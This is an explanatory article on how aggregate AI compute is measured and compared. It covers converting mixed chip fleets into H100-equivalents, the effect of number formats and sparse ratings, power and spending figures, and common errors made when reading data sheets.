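# Units for measuring aggregate AI compute: H100-equivalents, peak FLOP/s and power capacity

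## What is being added up: chips, operations per second and watts

Aggregate AI compute is the total computing capacity that a company, a country or the whole world has available for training and running AI models. That capacity comes from specialized processors called AI chips or accelerators. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon has a line named Trainium and Huawei has one named Ascend. Many large owners have a mixture of chips, so comparing two owners, or following one over time, requires converting the mixture into a single number. The usual choices are H100-equivalents (the fleet restated as a number of Nvidia H100 GPUs), peak operations per second, and megawatts of power.

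Counting chips would be simpler, but the totals can mislead because some chips are much faster than others. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Six months earlier, in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025), it had announced a plan to use up to one million Google TPUs. Suppose one company owned a million Trainium2 chips and another owned a million seventh-generation TPUs, called TPU7x or "Ironwood". Both could report a million AI chips, but the TPU owner would have about 3.6 times as much computing capacity according to the suppliers' ratings. Google Cloud, in *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, rates each TPU at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and AWS, in *Trainium2 Architecture*, rates each Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion.

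### What one operation is

A neural network stores what it has learned as large grids of numbers, or matrices. To process a sentence or an image, a computer turns the input into another grid of numbers and multiplies it by the stored ones, layer by layer. Most of the computation is therefore matrix multiplication, and an AI chip is a processor with dedicated circuits for doing much of it in parallel.

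Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains how to count the operations in a matrix multiplication. Each number in the result comes from taking a row of one matrix and a column of the other, multiplying them pair by pair, and adding up the products. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation. If the first matrix has M rows and K columns, and the second has K rows and N columns, the result has M × N entries. Each entry takes K multiplications and K additions, so the total is 2 × M × N × K operations. For two square matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, that is about 1.1 trillion operations, which an H100 at its full rated 16-bit speed would finish in roughly a thousandth of a second.

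Most of the numbers in AI computation are floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. An operation on them is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Some AI work uses whole numbers (integers) instead, and an operation on those is abbreviated with the more general term OP.

### Rates and totals

FLOP measures the amount of work done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the rate of that work. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (leo1oel, 2026) relates them as work = rate × time, just as distance = speed × time.

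Total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse because their abbreviations are so similar: "FLOPs" usually means the total and "FLOPS" the rate. In the discussion of a forum post titled *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, one participant corrected a comparison between the human brain and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Someone had mistaken the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 for a number of operations per second. Under the same assumptions about the brain, a brain would perform that many operations in around 100 days.

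A worked example shows how a fleet's speed becomes a total. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on some 500 large AI systems. The most powerful in March 2025 was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and contained 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Adding up the chips' rated speeds gave 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. No fleet runs at its full rated speed for long, because chips wait for data and for each other. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) put the usual range in AI training at 20% to 70% of peak. Take 40%, and let the whole fleet work on one model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

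2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is one of two methods in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*; the other uses the model's architecture and the amount of training data. The 40% is roughly what engineers call model FLOP utilization, the share of peak throughput used for arithmetic the model strictly requires.

Some laws refer to totals of this kind. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) explains that the EU AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP as potentially posing "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their developers. At the pace assumed above, Colossus would reach that total in about 35 hours, and a fleet a tenth the size would reach it in about two weeks. The size of a fleet therefore can't be worked out from a training run's total FLOP unless the run's duration is also known. A company's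 computing capacity is a rate, and every unit of capacity compared below is either a rate or a proxy for one.

### Fewer bits, more operations

A rate in FLOP/s is incomplete without the number format, which specifies how many bits encode each number and how. FP64 uses 64 bits and is standard in scientific simulation. AI work has moved from FP32 to the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16, and then to the 8-bit formats FP8 and INT8 (the latter for integers). The newest chips also support 4-bit formats. Pilz and colleagues liken the choice to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as "$15 billion", which takes less room but loses detail. Neural networks tolerate this loss well up to a point, and developers keep more bits where accuracy would otherwise suffer.

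Chips can calculate faster with shorter numbers because the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more fit in the same area. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. The trade publication xpu.pub infers that Google's Ironwood chip has two 8-bit multiply-and-add units on each 16-bit data path. That would fit Google's ratings of 2,307 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice that, 4,614 trillion, at 8 bits.

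Halving the number of bits doubles the peak rate on many chips, including the H100, but the ratio depends on the chip's design. Google rates its sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, at 918 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits, while the rating of Nvidia's new Rubin GPU more than quadruples between 16 and 8 bits, from 4 to 17.5 quadrillion. A figure in petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) can therefore be very misleading if the number format isn't given. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* warns that 100 petaflops at FP64 represents a more powerful machine than 100 petaflops at FP8.

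### Dense and sparse ratings

Chip makers often publish two speeds for the same chip and number format. The dense rating counts every operation in a matrix multiplication. The sparse rating assumes that a fixed share of the values are zeros, which the chip can skip, but still counts the skipped operations. Nvidia's version requires two of every four values to be zero, which doubles the rating.

Product pages usually show the higher figure. Nvidia's page for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with an asterisk. According to a footnote in Nvidia's data sheet, the starred figures assume sparsity and are half as high without it, so the dense 8-bit rating is 1,979 trillion. The product page also lists 1,979 trillion for 16-bit operations, but that is the sparse rating. A reader who copies "1,979 teraFLOPS" from one place and compares it with the same figure from another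 may therefore be off by a factor of two without noticing.

Programmers "basically ignored" the feature, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, because forcing half the values to zero reduced accuracy too much. Dense ratings are therefore the better guide to what a fleet can do, and both Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains public databases of AI hardware, use them. The ratio of sparse to dense ratings also isn't always two. AWS gives Trainium2 a single sparse rating of 2,563 trillion operations per second for both 8-bit and 16-bit work, which is about twice the dense rating at 8 bits and nearly four times the dense rating at 16.

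### Memory bandwidth and power

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes (groups of eight bits) a chip can move from its memory to its arithmetic units per second. An H100 moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it has to perform about 590 operations for each byte it fetches to reach its dense 8-bit rating. Multiplying two large matrices allows this because the chip uses every number many times, but multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers does not, so memory bandwidth limits the speed and the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time. The two fleets of a million chips each are closer in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, because a TPU7x has about 2.5 times the bandwidth of a Trainium2 but 3.6 times its 8-bit arithmetic rate.

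Measuring compute by electrical power ignores the chip's design. A watt is a rate of one joule per second, and a watt-hour is the energy one watt delivers in an hour, so watts correspond to FLOP/s and watt-hours to FLOP. When a company announces a one-gigawatt (billion-watt) data center, the figure is the most power the site can draw at any moment, not the total energy it will use. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus required about 300 megawatts. Drawing that much continuously for 90 days would use 648 gigawatt-hours. Real consumption is lower. For supercomputers where they had both figures, peak power was on average 1.5 times the average draw during a benchmark test. At that ratio, Colossus would use about 430 gigawatt-hours in 90 days.

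A power figure also depends on which equipment it counts. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, so 200,000 chips drawing that much account for only 140 of Colossus's 300 megawatts, and servers, networking and cooling use the rest.

### The families of unit

Nvidia's specifications for its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, let readers measure one fleet in nearly every unit. They list figures for a single chip and for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips. The site-level figures have become the most prominent. When Nvidia presented Rubin at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, the hardware publication ServeTheHome reminded readers that the numbers on the slide were for a whole site, not one GPU. The highest site-level figure, 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, is a sparse 4-bit rating. The dense 16-bit rating of the same 40,000 chips is 1.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twelfth of that.

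Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that an AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt, with roughly two-thirds spent on computing equipment and one-third on real estate and power infrastructure. The last row of the table applies that average to the Rubin site. The H100-equivalent figure is the site's dense 8-bit rating divided by that of one H100.

| Unit | What it holds fixed | Who typically quotes it | The 100 MW Rubin site |
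|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Nothing about performance; every chip counts as one | AI companies, governments announcing national projects | 40,000 GPUs |
| Peak operations per second | Number format, and dense or sparse rating | Chip makers, researchers, governments in export rules | 7 × 10²⁰ (8-bit, dense) |
| Reference-chip equivalents | The rating of one chosen chip in one format | Independent analysts | About 354,000 H100-equivalents |
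| Memory bandwidth | Bytes moved per second, whatever the arithmetic | Chip makers | About 800 quadrillion bytes per second |
| Power | Electrical capacity, up to a stated boundary | Utilities, data center developers, AI companies | 100 MW |
| Money spent | Currency, price year and what the sum includes | AI companies, investors, economists | About $4.1 billion |

Money is the loosest of these measures. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware of Colossus at $7 billion, or about $23 billion per gigawatt, but this excludes the building, so it is not directly comparable with Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt. Company-wide spending is even harder to convert, because it also pays for land, buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Capital expenditures by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle totaled roughly $97 billion in 2020. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the total was above $400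 billion in 2025 and is projected to be twice that in 2026.

Owners and users of AI chips tend to publish the figures that are hardest to compare. Anthropic's April 2026 statement about Amazon gave a chip count (over a million), a power figure (up to 5 gigawatts) and a sum of money (more than $100 billion over ten years), but not operations per second. Nvidia describes a Japanese national project by its chip count, 27,500 Rubin GPUs. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Epoch's analysts therefore often have to work backward from power capacity and spending, and they call many of the resulting estimates substantially uncertain.

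Epoch AI publishes its estimates in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales* explains that a familiar chip is far easier to picture than a total in operations per second, and that the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of Google's H100-equivalents.

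## How a mixed fleet is converted into H100-equivalents

To convert a fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), an analyst needs the number of chips of each type and each type's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations. Multiplying number by rate and adding up the products gives the fleet's total operations per second. Dividing that total by the H100's own rating, 1.979 quadrillion, turns it into a number of H100s. Epoch AI uses this formula in its database of large data centers:

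H100e = Σ (number of chips × dense 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The Σ sums over all the chip types in the fleet. Each type has a fixed conversion rate, equal to its rating divided by the H100's. A Trainium2 is worth 1,299 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.66 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips running at its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at the end of 2025. At 0.66 H100e each, those chips equal about 470,000 H100e.

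Suppose an owner has a mixed fleet of five types of chip, with 100,000 of each. The table's figure for the GB200, a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The rating for Huawei's Ascend 910C is an estimate.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e per chip | H100e for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
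| Nvidia GB200 (one GPU) | about 5,000 | 2.53 | 253,000 |
| Google TPU7x | 4,614 | 2.33 | 233,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 | 66,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,580 | 0.80 | 80,000 |
| Whole fleet | | | about 730,000 |

The owner's 500,000 chips are equivalent to about 730,000 H100e, and two-thirds of that capacity comes from the GB200s and TPUs. If all 500,000 chips were Trainium2s, the total would be about 330,000 H100e. If they were all GB200s, it would be about 1.26 million.

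In a report on Huawei's chip production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. After conversion, Huawei's output is 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's is 23 million, a ratio of one to 26. The gap widens because the average Nvidia chip in that estimate is worth 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip is worth 0.6.

### Why the reference chip is an H100

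Dividing by the H100's rating doesn't change how fleets compare. A fleet that can perform three times as many operations per second as another also has three times the H100-equivalents, and the ratio would be the same with any other reference chip. The division only makes the numbers easier to read, which is why Epoch AI chose a chip as familiar as the H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI compute at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, or about 3 × 10²² operations per second.

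The choice of 8-bit ratings matters more, because the ratio between two chips can change with the number format. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes that major AI labs now train with 8-bit numbers and that 8-bit formats are also widespread in inference (running a finished model). The rating can be for either floating-point or integer operations.

As recently as October 2024, Epoch's analysts used 16-bit ratings instead. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) estimated how many Nvidia chips and TPUs the largest technology companies owned, using the H100's dense 16-bit rating of 989 trillion operations per second as the standard. Its conversion of Nvidia's chips was also much rougher than today's. It divided revenue by typical prices, treating all chips sold in 2022 as A100s (the H100's predecessor) and all those sold from 2023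 on as H100s, which gave about 3 million H100-equivalents sold between early 2022 and mid-2024. This method automatically counted a slower, cheaper chip as a fraction of an H100, which works if price is proportional to performance. The analysts noted that it does not work for the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

Moving from 16 to 8 bits left many exchange rates unchanged. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper about matrix multiplication on Huawei chips, gives the A100's 16-bit rating as 312 trillion operations per second, which makes an A100 worth 312 ÷ 989, or 0.32 of an H100. At 8 bits the figures are 624 and 1,979, which again gives 0.32. But a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16 counts for half as much under the current rule as it did under the 16-bit one. A company with many such chips could therefore appear to have less compute in the newer figures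 without having lost any chips.

Some chips have no 8-bit mode. For these, Epoch AI uses the chip's 16-bit rating, and the result depends on which H100 rating it is divided by. The Huawei report divides the 16-bit rating of the Ascend 910C, which has no 8-bit floating-point mode, by the H100's 16-bit rating. If the 910C's rating is 780 trillion FLOP/s, as SemiAnalysis believes, this gives 0.79 H100e. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit rating would give 0.39.

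The higher figure is the better estimate for the 910C because the chip can use 8-bit integers (INT8). *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes running DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese language model, on these chips with most of the heavy arithmetic in INT8. The lower figure would make sense for a chip that had to do 8-bit work at its 16-bit speed.

### Other reference chips

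Some sources compare chips to a reference other than the H100. Some press reports describe Chinese chips as a percentage of an A100, and IFP, a Washington think tank, has used Nvidia's newer B300. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As, a Blackwell chip intended for China, would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with equivalent peak performance and memory bandwidth.

Converting from one reference chip to another takes one multiplication, by the ratio of the two chips' ratings in the same number format:

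- 1 million A100-equivalents × 0.32 = about 320,000 H100e
- 100,000 GB200-equivalents × 2.53 = about 253,000 H100e

One B300-equivalent is worth about 2.3 or 2.5 H100e, depending on the version of the B300. Nvidia sells the chip on its own and in servers named GB300, where its rating is about 10% higher. The number format can matter far more. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling to China, the United States would have between 21 and 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether Blackwell chips counted at their 8-bit or their 4-bit rating. Converting a B300-equivalent figure that relies on 4-bit ratings into H100e requires the original chip counts, because the usual factor of 2.3 or 2.5 doesn't apply.

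The H100 is also becoming less familiar. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, a January 2026 article in The Decoder, reports that the H100 had fallen below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the B300 brought in the majority. One GPU from the following generation, Rubin, is worth about 8.8 H100e. A million H100e once meant roughly a million physical chips. Today it could mean 396,000 GB200s or 113,000 Rubins, so a reader who pictures a million chips will greatly overestimate the number of buildings needed to house them.

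Replacing the H100 with a newer chip would fix this for a few years at most, and anyone comparing new figures with old ones would have to convert them first. It seems better to keep the H100 as the unit in the data and add a translation in the text ("about 400,000 GB200s"). A more serious weakness of the H100 as a standard is that Nvidia's specifications list no 4-bit rating for it. If most AI work moves to 4-bit numbers, analysts will have to either switch to another chip or compare other chips' 4-bit ratings with the H100's 8-bit rating.

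### Traps in the data sheets

The formula is simple, so most mistakes come from its inputs. An obvious one is using a sparse rating in the numerator when the 1.979 quadrillion in the denominator is a dense rating. Using a GB200's sparse rating of about 10 quadrillion makes it worth 5.05 H100e instead of 2.53.

Using the H100's sparse rating in the denominator as well would cancel the error for Nvidia's chips but create a new one for Google's. The TPU7x's rating of 4,614 trillion is already dense, so dividing it by the H100's sparse 3,958 trillion gives 1.17 H100e, half the correct value. Copying the most prominent number from each manufacturer's page therefore underrates TPUs by a factor of two relative to Nvidia's GPUs.

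#### Three meanings of "GB200"

The name GB200 officially refers to a module, or "superchip", that combines two Blackwell GPUs with one of Nvidia's Grace processors. Thirty-six of these modules make up a server rack with 72 GPUs, the GB200 NVL72. In everyday use, people also write "GB200" for a single GPU inside such a rack, as the tables here do. An announcement of "50,000 GB200s" therefore has three possible meanings:

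| Meaning of "50,000 GB200s" | Number of GPUs | H100e | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 50,000 | 126,000 | about 105 MW |
| Two-GPU modules | 100,000 | 253,000 | about 210 MW |
| 72-GPU racks | 3,600,000 | 9.1 million | about 7,500 MW |

The last column uses Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts per GPU, which includes each GPU's share of the servers and networking. Analysts can use these power estimates to rule out some readings. No single site has 7,500 megawatts of computing equipment, so an announcement about one data center can't mean racks. Telling GPUs from modules is harder because the two readings differ only by a factor of two and published power figures are often uncertain. In Epoch AI's experience, a phrase like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, but its analysts check other sources in each case.

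The GB200 and the B200 are a smaller source of ambiguity. They contain the same type of GPU, but Epoch AI notes that the version in GB200 systems is rated about 10% higher than a standalone B200. For a fleet of a million GPUs, confusing the two would shift the total by roughly 250,000 H100e.

#### Dies and packages

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component that holds one or more dies and their memory. A Blackwell GPU has two large processor dies in one package. Most people count the package as one GPU, and the ratings in this section apply to the whole package.

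Nvidia has not always counted this way. In late 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a slide that listed 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped through October, excluding China. The small print read "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". Epoch AI concluded that Huang was counting dies and that Nvidia had shipped 3 million GPUs in the usual sense. Multiplying 6 million by 2.53 would give over 15 million H100e, as much as Epoch's January 2026 estimate for every AI chip in the world.

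Nvidia's revenue supports the lower count. Epoch's lowest price estimate for a GPU in a GB200 system is $33,000. At that price, 6 million GPUs would have brought in $198 billion. Nvidia's revenue from all computing products was $111 billion from February through October 2025, and Blackwell had brought in only about $11 billion in the quarter before that.

The same confusion affects product names. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the "NVL144", after its number of dies, and in 2026 renamed the same rack "NVL72", after its number of packages. Even trackers with an explicit counting rule can be unclear. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) says it counts Grace-Blackwell parts "by GPU dies", so that one NVL72 rack equals 72 GPUs, but the rack has 72 packages and 144 dies.

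Huawei's 910C also has two dies, so the company's CloudMatrix384 system, named for its 384 chips, contains 768 dies. Multiplying 384 by the rating for one die would give half the system's capacity.

#### H100s that are not worth one H100e

The reference chip is the H100 SXM, a module that plugs into a server board. Nvidia has also sold the H100 as an expansion card, the H100 PCIe, which draws at most half as much power. The card's dense 8-bit rating is 1,513 trillion operations per second, so it counts as 0.76 H100e.

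The H100 NVL, another card, is more confusing because its published rating has changed. A 2023 Nvidia data sheet listed 188 gigabytes of memory and 7,916 trillion operations per second, but both figures were for a pair of cards, and the operations rating assumed sparsity. Nvidia's current product page lists a single card with 94 gigabytes and a sparse rating of 3,341 trillion, which makes it worth 0.84 H100e. Mistaking the 2023 rating for one card's dense rating would give 4.0 H100e, almost five times the correct value.

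Newer and older chips in the same family can also differ in ways that H100-equivalents don't measure. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80, but it has the same peak FLOP/s, so it counts as exactly one H100e.

The largest gap is with the H20, the slowed-down chip for China. Its score under US export rules, which multiply a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, is 2,368. Dividing by eight gives 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.15 H100e. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, which is equivalent to only about 150,000 H100e, even though the H20 belongs to the same "Hopper" generation as the H100.

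### Chips with unpublished or disputed ratings

Chinese chips often have several conflicting ratings, whereas Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips usually have one authoritative rating. Epoch AI found that the most common 16-bit figure for Huawei's Ascend 910B is 320 trillion operations per second, but that versions of the chip range from 280 to 400 trillion. For the 910C, sources usually give 800 trillion, which may be rounded, while SemiAnalysis gives 780 trillion. The first version of *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gave 376 trillion per die, or 752 trillion per package.

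Epoch's analysts convert the whole range. The 910B's 8-bit rating is twice its 16-bit rating, so its 8-bit range is 560 to 800 trillion, or 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. They found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C and assumed that its rating also doubles, to roughly 1,500 to 1,600 trillion, or 0.76 to 0.81 H100e. The bottom of that range is almost exactly double the 752 trillion in the CloudMatrix paper.

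The analysts then use a Monte Carlo model, a program that repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the total. It also varies the number of chips, because Huawei does not publish its sales. The middle result and the range containing 90% of results were:

| Year | Huawei chips, in H100e | 90% range | From the 910B | From the 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 | 140,000 | 40,000 |
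| 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 | 70,000 | 460,000 |

The 2025 estimate is more precise in relative terms, probably in part because most of Huawei's capacity that year came from the 910C, whose published ratings are close together, while in 2024 most of it came from the 910B.

A newer chip can count for fewer H100-equivalents than its predecessor. Epoch AI counts Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, as about half an H100, based on its rating of 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, while the older 910C counts as 0.8. Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies, about 400 square millimeters each instead of 665, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. The 950 outperforms the 910C only at 4 bits, where it is rated at 2 quadrillion operations per second.

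These exchange rates are enough to reconstruct Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. It expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million chips of the 950 series and 430,000 of the 910C:

- 1,070,000 × 0.505 = about 541,000 H100e
- 430,000 × 0.789 = about 339,000 H100e

The sum is 880,000 H100e, which matches Epoch's figure. Counting the 910C at its 16-bit speed against the H100's 8-bit rating would lower the total to about 710,000. This would be a substantial drop for Huawei but would hardly affect the comparison with Nvidia, since Huawei's output would go from 3.8% of Nvidia's to 3.1%.

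Less is known about the Siyuan 590, the main AI chip of Beijing-based Cambricon. Epoch AI uses a reported rating of 512 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, which makes the chip worth 0.26 H100e. This agrees with press reports that the 590 has about 80% of an A100's performance, because 512 is 82% of the A100's 624. Two other sources imply higher values. A slide reportedly from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder gives a 16-bit rating of 345 trillion operations per second, or 0.35 of an H100 at the same precision. The research firm Bernstein gives the chip an export-control score of 4,493, which converts to 0.28 H100e.

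Using the highest of these figures instead of the lowest would raise Cambricon's compute by about a third. Epoch estimates that Cambricon sold around 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025, which would be worth 29,000 H100e at the lowest rating and 38,000 at the highest. That difference is too small to matter in an estimate of world compute, since the chip designers that Epoch tracks sold more than 10 million H100e that year. But it could change whether Cambricon ranks above or below another small Chinese chip designer.

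Some chips are not converted because too little is known about them. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but not how many of each model. Epoch thinks most were older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has released little information about its Maia chips. Epoch leaves both families out of its totals, along with chips from Intel and several startups, and estimates that the missing chips together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

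## How the number format changes the exchange rate between chips

Converting a fleet into H100-equivalents requires choosing a number format, usually 8-bit. The choice would not matter if halving the bit length always doubled every chip's rated speed, because the ratio between any two chips would stay the same. A similar assumption underlies US export rules, which multiply a chip's speed by the bit length.

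The doubling itself isn't essential. An exchange rate stays fixed as long as the chip and the H100 speed up by the same factor. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so:

H100e at 8 bits = H100e at 16 bits × (the chip's own speed-up from 16 to 8 bits ÷ 2)

Amazon's Trainium3 speeds up by a factor of 3.75, which raises its value from 0.68 H100e to 1.27.

The table gives dense ratings in trillions of operations per second, with the ratio to the H100 in parentheses. NVIDIA publishes B200 and B300 figures for servers with eight GPUs, often with sparsity, so the entries are the dense ratings divided by eight. The A100's 16-bit and INT8 ratings are half the sparse figures listed by the reseller Exxact. The MI300X's ratings are approximate because they come from AMD's comparisons with the newer MI355X, as reported by Wccftech. The Ascend 910C's ratings are estimates. The H100 has no 4-bit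 mode, so the ratios in the FP4 column compare a chip's 4-bit rating with the H100's 8-bit rating. A dash means the chip lacks the format or no rating was available.

| Chip | FP64 | 16-bit | FP8 | INT8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 20 (0.3) | 312 (0.32) | – | 624 (0.32) | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 (1) | 989 (1) | 1,979 (1) | 1,979 (1) | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 (0.55) | 2,250 (2.27) | 4,500 (2.27) | 4,500 (2.27) | 9,000 (4.5) |
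| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 (0.02) | 2,250 (2.27) | 4,500 (2.27) | 190 (0.1) | 13,500 (6.8) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 (0.49) | 4,000 (4.04) | 17,500 (8.84) | 250 (0.13) | 35,000 (17.7) |
| Google TPU v4 | – | 275 (0.28) | – | 275 (0.14) | – |
| Google TPU v5p | – | 459 (0.46) | 459 (0.23) | 918 (0.46) | – |
| Google TPU v6e (Trillium) | – | 918 (0.93) | 918 (0.46) | 1,836 (0.93) | – |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | – | 2,307 (2.33) | 4,614 (2.33) | – | – |
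| Amazon Trainium2 | – | 667 (0.67) | 1,299 (0.66) | – | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | – | 671 (0.68) | 2,517 (1.27) | – | 2,517 (1.3) |
| AMD MI300X | 160 (2.4) | 1,300 (1.3) | 2,600 (1.3) | 2,600 (1.3) | – |
| AMD MI355X | 79 (1.17) | 2,517 (2.54) | 5,033 (2.54) | 5,033 (2.54) | 10,066 (5.1) |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | – | 780 (0.79) | – | 1,560 (0.79) | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | – | – | 1,000 (0.51) | – | 2,000 (1.0) |

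### Where the doubling rule holds

The A100, B200, TPU7x, MI300X and MI355X each have the same exchange rate at 16 and 8 bits, and Trainium2's differs by less than 3% between the two. The B200 and MI355X double their speed again at 4 bits. The Ascend 910C's 8-bit rating is an assumed doubling, so it can't be used to check whether that chip's exchange rate stays the same.

Older data fit the rule less well. In its 2023 study of hardware trends, Epoch AI compared chips' speeds in shorter formats with their own speeds at FP32. The average gain was about 8 times for FP16, 13 times for INT8 and 18 times for 4-bit integers. Going from 16 to 8 bits multiplied the average gain by about 1.6, and going from 8 to 4 bits by about 1.4. These averages cover different sets of chips, so they don't show how much any one chip sped up. They also leave out chips that were no faster in the shorter format, and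 including those chips would have lowered the averages.

The rule fails at 64 bits. It implies that a chip should be four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, but the H100 is about 15 times as fast, the B200 about 60 times and the B300 about 1,800 times. Measured at 64 bits, a B300 would be worth one-fiftieth of an H100. Chip designers have been giving up 64-bit speed because it isn't useful for AI. AMD halved the MI355X's 64-bit matrix throughput compared with its predecessor, according to heise online's *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X*.

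Comparisons that mix FP64 with a shorter format can be even more misleading. When Google announced Ironwood in 2025, at least one headline credited a full system of 9,216 chips with 24 times the performance of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Buntz (2025), in *Hold your exaflops! Why comparing AI clusters to supercomputers is bananas*, pointed out that Google's 42.5 exaflops (quintillion operations per second) was a peak rating at FP8, while El Capitan's 1.7 exaflops was a measured speed at FP64. El Capitan has about 44,000 AMD MI300A chips, which AMD rates at 1,961 trillion 8-bit operations per second each, so its peak 8-bit speed is about 86 exaflops, twice that of the Google system.

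Buntz also multiplied large matrices on an A100 and found that FP16 was about 15 times as fast as FP64, close to the ratio of the chip's rated speeds in the two formats. But when he used FP16 to add up millions of numbers, the result was meaningless.

### Where it fails

The simplest exception is the TPU v4, an older Google chip. Google Cloud's *TPU v4* lists 275 trillion operations per second for both BF16 and INT8, so the chip is worth 0.28 H100e at 16 bits and 0.14 at 8 bits.

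Trainium3 is an exception in the other direction, since AWS rates it less than 1% faster than Trainium2 at 16 bits but almost twice as fast at 8 bits. Replacing 100,000 Trainium2s with Trainium3s would add about 400 H100e by 16-bit ratings and about 62,000 by 8-bit ratings.

The reason is how many numbers the chip's matrix circuits can take in at once. AWS lists an input of 8 × 128 values per clock cycle for MXFP8, a version of FP8 in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor, and 2 × 128 for other formats without sparsity. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* gives the same speed for MXFP4, the 4-bit version, as for MXFP8, so using 4-bit numbers on a Trainium3 saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

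Nvidia's B300 has the same 16-bit and FP8 ratings as the B200, but its dense FP4 rating is 50% higher. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that Nvidia gave up INT8 and FP64 performance to achieve this. At INT8, the B300 is less than a third as fast as an A100, a chip from 2020. The B200 and B300 have the same sparse FP4 rating, 18 quadrillion operations per second, so the FP4 improvement appears only in the dense rating.

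Rubin's speedup is also larger at lower precision. It is 1.8 times as fast as a B200 at 16 bits and 3.9 times as fast at FP8 and FP4. Nvidia also lists a higher FP4 figure for inference, 50 quadrillion FLOP/s, but labels it as sparse in a footnote. Dividing that figure by the B200's dense rating would give a ratio of 5.6 instead of 3.9.

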